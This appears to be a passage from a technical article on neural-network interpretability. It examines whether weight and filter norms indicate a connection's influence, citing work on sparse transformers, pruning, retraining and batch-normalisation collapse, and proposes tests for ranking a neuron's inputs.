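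A calculation shows why they can't be. The weights between features form a symmetric matrix of rank at most 20. If every feature has a weight of 1 to itself, the squares of all the entries add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The features' weights to themselves contribute 100, so the squares of the unwanted weights add up to at least 400. That gives each unwanted weight a typical size of at least 0.2.

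In this model, the useful weights are much larger than the interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly therefore built another model, in which each feature connects to a random selection of others, and squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions. The useful weights and the interference now overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. Training a second copy from a different random start helped to distinguish them, because the useful weights tended to agree between copies. They describe the work as very preliminary.

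Turner and colleagues then found interference in a network trained on real text. Their model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the predictions worse, but Turner and colleagues estimated that it changes the model's output probabilities only about a thousandth as much as the most influential weights from "IN".

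A weight's size is sometimes informative. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text connected it to pieces of Chinese characters, and they were useful. But across the whole model, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. When they removed the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only about 0.01, while removing the same number by size raised it far more.

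Training sets the weights of a kernel between two neurons directly, so the kernel isn't a product of this kind. The term applies more naturally to weights between features, and probably also to expanded weights through a bottleneck, which pass through a few channels as the toy model's weights pass through 20 dimensions. A large expanded weight in InceptionV1 could therefore be a side effect of the bottleneck rather than a connection that helps the network.

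### Training networks with few non-zero weights

One proposed answer is to train networks that have no long tail. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

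They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. One circuit, which decides whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes (neurons or other single channels) and 9 connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, few enough for a person to check every one. The six main channels of a circuit that counts nested brackets have many more connections, 283, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

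In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and checked the rule on new text. Rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights had no short explanation.

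Gao and colleagues estimated that the method needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of an ordinary model with similar abilities, and they found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists both problems. All of this evidence comes from language models, and even a sparse vision network wouldn't show whether an ordinary one depends on its small weights.

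Circuits found by pruning may also misrepresent how the model works. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also tested the pruning method on a nonsense task the model had never learned, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. A commenter on the post suggests that, with many nodes available to delete, pruning can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel in a way that gives the right answer.

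### Testing how much the top inputs explain

For a single convolutional neuron, a simpler test avoids much of this trouble. Rank the neuron's inputs by kernel norm, keep the top 50, and replace every other contribution with its average over the dataset. If *z* is the original pre-activation and $z_{50}$ the new one, the share of its variance that the kept inputs explain is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z-z_{50})^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

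As with single removals, this takes only one pass over the images. The norm doesn't depend on images, so accidental cancellations in the test set can't affect the ranking.

It is worth repeating the calculation with the top 50 removed and the others kept, much as Gao and colleagues tested their circuits both ways. The squared correlation between the new and original pre-activations is a poor substitute for *R*², as the earlier neuron with 50 norms of 1 and 206 norms of 0.3 shows:

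| Correlation between any two contributions | Inputs kept | *R*² | Squared correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top 50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0 | Other 206 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | Top 50 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | Other 206 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Even when the inputs' correlation with each other is only 0.1, the top 50 inputs together correlate almost perfectly with the neuron's output. The low-ranked inputs together correlate slightly better with it and also explain more of its variance.

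Omitted inputs can still cancel by chance. If the identical channels with weights of +1 and −1 both fall outside the top 50, leaving them out causes no error, and the test does not show that the neuron reads them. The comment on Drori's post recommends deleting random subsets instead of everything outside the circuit. Here, that means restoring a random half of the omitted inputs and measuring again. If *R*² falls sharply, the good result depended on cancellation.

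The last comparison is with the 50 inputs whose contributions vary most on a separate set of images. If these inputs explain 90% of the variance and the top 50 by norm explain 70%, ranking by norm selects the wrong inputs. If both sets explain 70%, the choice of ranking matters less, and much of the neuron's behaviour probably comes from many small contributions that no short list would include.

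## What pruning results show about influence

Keeping a neuron's top inputs and discarding the rest is a small pruning experiment. Engineers prune on a much larger scale to make networks faster, and many choose what to delete by norm. *PruneNAS* (2026) still lists weight magnitude among the standard scores for channels, on the assumption that smaller weights contribute less to the output. Networks pruned this way often work almost as well as the originals. This may be because the assumption is correct, but another part of the procedure could also explain it.

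### Removing the smallest, random and largest filters

Li and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and removed the half of the filters with the smallest L1 norms from the first convolutional layer and from each of the last six. They then retrained the network for a quarter of its original training time. The pruned network had 64% fewer parameters and needed 34% less computation, yet its error fell slightly, from 6.75% to 6.60%.

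Li and colleagues also removed random filters and the filters with the largest norms, to test whether other choices would have done as well. Removing the filters with the smallest norms preserved accuracy better than removing random ones in most layers, and in every layer when they removed 90% of the filters. Accuracy dropped quickly when they removed the filters with the largest norms. They describe no retraining for this comparison, so it appears to measure immediate damage. It is good evidence that a filter's norm is related to its influence on accuracy.

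The result is surprising at first, because this VGG-16 has batch normalisation after every convolution, which cancels the scale of a filter. A likely explanation is that some filters were idle and had been shrunk by weight decay, which is part of the training settings borrowed from ResNet. Li and colleagues also found that layers whose sorted norms fell steeply tolerated pruning better than layers whose norms were nearly equal. The norm may therefore have identified filters that did almost nothing, without ranking the active ones correctly.

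Each of the layers with 512 feature maps could lose at least 60% of its filters without affecting accuracy. With retraining, the figure rose to almost 90%. Removing the additional filters affected accuracy before retraining, but the network could learn to work without them.

### What retraining can repair

If retraining can replace what the removed filters did, the final accuracy depends less on which filters we remove. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on ImageNet in *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018). They pruned one layer at a time, starting from the last, and retrained briefly after each layer and again at the end. In ResNet-50, they pruned the first layer of each block.

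| Accuracy after retraining | 25% of filters removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, random filters | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| VGG-16, smallest L1 norms | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50, random filters | 72.2% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50, smallest L1 norms | 71.4% | 67.7% | 61.0% |

The L1 norm was about two points ahead of random selection in VGG-16 and slightly behind it in ResNet-50 when the networks were retrained on only a tenth of the training images. When Mittal and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on all the images with half its filters removed, the L1 norm's lead shrank to 0.6 points. *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) also found random selection generally as good as the L1 norm, particularly when pruning was light.

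Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy after pruning each layer but before retraining it. Removing the filters with the smallest norms reduced accuracy less than random removal did, but only in the first four layers. This is a more serious problem for the norm than the results after retraining, and it partly conflicts with Li and colleagues' comparison. The experiments used different datasets, and Mittal and colleagues had already pruned and retrained the later layers before pruning the earlier ones.

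Li and colleagues' method fixes in advance how many filters each layer keeps, so every selection produces a network of the same shape. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained networks of these shapes from random weights, using roughly the same computing budget as for the original large network. The smaller VGG-16 reached 93.8% accuracy when trained this way, compared with 93.4% when pruned and retrained. For the more heavily pruned ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the figures were 72.9% and 72.3%. If a network can do equally well without inheriting any filters, the pruned network's final accuracy can't show that the norm selected the right ones.

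Li and colleagues had found the opposite. Their pruned ResNet-56 had an error of 6.9%, while a network of the same shape trained from scratch had an error of 8.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that such differences come from less carefully chosen training settings and unequal computing budgets. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) disputes Liu and colleagues' conclusion on similar grounds, and reports that pruned networks beat training from scratch when retraining uses a better learning-rate schedule. It is therefore unsettled whether inherited weights help, but the outcome clearly depends on the schedule, which has nothing to do with what the removed filters did.

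Retraining also makes more elaborate scores hard to distinguish. In *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022) compared six scores, including L1 and L2 norms, gradients and the change in the network's output when a channel is masked. For each score, they sampled 100 random sets of layer widths, pruned the network to each, and retrained the most promising. The retrained ResNet-50 networks had errors between 24.3% and 24.8%. The L2 norm did best and the L1 norm worst in both ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. The two norms usually choose nearly the same filters within a layer, so most of this spread probably comes from the layer widths and chance.

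Newer results on language models follow the same pattern. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) found large differences between pruning scores when the remaining weights were not adjusted after pruning. With adjustment, the differences disappeared as the models grew larger.

### Higher accuracy after removing the largest filters

Final accuracy can even give the reverse of the right order. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, pruned networks repeatedly while they were still training on CIFAR-10. They measured how well accuracy survived each pruning step:

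$$\text{stability}=\frac{\text{accuracy just after pruning}}{\text{accuracy just before pruning}}$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the stability is 0.75.

"The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff in Neural Network Pruning" compares the effects of removing the smallest, largest or random filters from the last four convolutional layers of a VGG11 and a ResNet18. Removing the largest filters reduced accuracy more at first, as we would expect if large filters matter more. But the networks recovered within a few epochs and could end with higher test accuracy than those that had lost their smallest filters. Across all the runs, the correlation between stability (how much accuracy a network kept immediately after pruning) and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. If we judged filters by final accuracy, the largest would therefore seem to matter least.

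Bartoldson and colleagues argue that pruning helps because it acts like noise, forcing the rest of the network to learn more robust features. To test this, they set large filters to zero for 50 batches and then let them train again. Final accuracy was similar to when the filters were removed permanently. The benefit therefore came from disturbing the network during training, so it isn't evidence that the filters were useless.

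The effect has limits. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed more of the largest filters in each step, final accuracy fell. The correlation weakened as the steps grew and was no longer significant for the largest steps. Removing the largest filters from ResNet18 also lost its advantage when the total share of parameters removed rose from 46% to 59%. Most of the experiments used no weight decay or data augmentation, although the negative relationship also appeared in three ResNets trained with both.

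The VGG11 filters were ranked by L2 norm, but the ResNet18 filters in the main experiment were ranked by the size of their activations, so only part of this evidence concerns weight norms. The correlations also cover different step sizes, so they don't measure how well a filter's norm predicts the damage from removing it.

### When norms are too close to rank

Even a good score can't rank filters usefully if they all receive nearly the same value. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of four filters with norms of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. The first has the smallest norm, but that is a weak reason to delete it, because a 3% difference in activation scale would outweigh the difference between 0.91 and 0.93.

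*Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018) reports narrow ranges of filter norms in real networks. The norms in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-110 spanned about 0.3, compared with 1.7 in the first. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the smallest norm was about 0.8, so even the lowest-ranked filter might contribute a lot. The paper proposes scoring each filter by its distance from the others instead of by its norm, so that pruning removes filters that others could replace.

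Huang and colleagues found that the L1 norm, the L2 norm and two versions of the distance score rank filters similarly, with rank correlations above 0.9 within most convolutional layers. In the third convolutional layer of a VGG-16, all four scores ranked the same eight filters first for pruning. Because the scores are so similar, their agreement is not independent confirmation that those filters are unimportant. Scores based on activations, gradients or batch normalisation agreed with the norms in some layers and differed considerably in others.

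We can check for near-equal norms before using a ranking. Huang and colleagues divide the variance of a layer's scores by their mean, and distrust the ranking if the result is close to zero. But doubling all the weights doubles this measure, even though the ranking stays the same. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean is better because that ratio doesn't change when the weights are scaled.

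The result also needs something to compare it with. Suppose a filter's *d* weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. According to Huang and colleagues' estimates, its L2 norm then has a mean of about σ√*d* and a standard deviation of about σ/√2, so

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

This is how much the norms would vary by chance if training had treated all the filters alike.

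| Weights included in the norm | *d* | Variation expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One 3×3 kernel | 9 | 24% |
| 3×3 filter over 64 input channels | 576 | 2.9% |
| 3×3 filter over 256 input channels | 2,304 | 1.5% |
| 3×3 filter over 512 input channels | 4,608 | 1.0% |

The four norms in the example vary by 0.8%, so their order means little for filters of any of these sizes. For a filter with 2,304 weights, the variation expected by chance is 1.5% for the L2 norm and 1.6% for the L1 norm. Huang and colleagues conclude that the order is less meaningful for L2 norms than for L1 norms, but that depends on their choice of measure.

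Kernel norms vary much more because each kernel has so few weights. Among 256 random 3×3 kernels, the largest norm would typically be about 1.7 times the average. A list of a neuron's strongest inputs could therefore look clearly ordered even if training had not favoured any of them. The top kernels might still contribute more than the others, but their norms would not be evidence that the network had learned a specific connection.

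If the 50th and 51st norms, on either side of the cut, differ by less than 1%, we can also swap some filters across the cut and see whether the damage changes. Huang and colleagues tried something similar by removing random filters with nearly equal scores and retraining, 20 times for each type of score. When they used the L2 norm to remove a tenth of the filters from a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100, final accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 72.7%. They suggest that the scores may not represent importance, but accuracy might also vary if the same pruned network were retrained 20 times.

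### Measuring damage before retraining

Accuracy immediately after filters are removed, without retraining, is the pruning measurement most directly related to influence. *TPV* (2025) compares pruning scores this way on ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2, using the same pruning schedule for every score so that any differences in accuracy come from the scores. Scores based on γ, such as Ye and colleagues', need the same test.

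Pruning is not a useful way to compare scores if we remove too many filters at once. *AgenticPruner* (2026) reports that ResNet-50's accuracy immediately after pruning was about 0.1% with L1 norms, L2 norms or gradients, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. After long retraining, the three versions reached 75.1%, 75.9% and 77.0%. The choice of score can therefore matter after retraining, but these figures don't show which score best identified the least influential filters in the original network.

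Batch normalisation causes much of this collapse, as *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) showed for individual weights. Pruning reduces the variance of a neuron's pre-activation, but the batch normalisation layer still divides by the standard deviation from before pruning, so its output varies less than it did. This reduction compounds through the network, so if each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance it receives, only 7% is left at the end. After 90% of its weights were pruned, a ResNet-20 assigned more than 99% of images to a single class.

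Saikumar and Varghese removed the smallest 80% of the weights from a ResNet-152 and a MobileNet, then recomputed the stored means and variances with 6,400 images, without changing the remaining weights. Recomputing these statistics raised accuracy from 0.9% to 68.2% in the ResNet-152 and from 0.1% to 43.4% in the MobileNet. Most of the immediate damage in the ResNet-152 therefore came from outdated statistics, not the loss of essential weights.

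We should still keep the old statistics when measuring what one filter does in the trained network, as when deleting a single kernel. When comparing ways of removing many filters, results with both the old and new statistics are worth reporting, because the new statistics can reveal differences that the collapse hides.

Saikumar and Varghese's results before any repair give some support to weight magnitude as a measure of influence. In MobileNet, removing random weights did far more damage than removing the smallest ones, and more elaborate scores improved on magnitude by at most two points. But these results concern large groups of individual weights, and they don't show that magnitude ranks the kernels of one neuron correctly.

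A fair test of filter norms compares the effects of removing the filters with the smallest norms in a layer, those with the largest, and perhaps twenty random sets, with the same small number of filters removed each time. It measures the loss or the class scores as well as accuracy. If removing the smallest filters does about as much damage as removing a typical random set, the norm isn't a useful guide to influence in that layer. Testing kernel norms requires deleting kernels instead of filters, as Hamblin and colleagues did without retraining.
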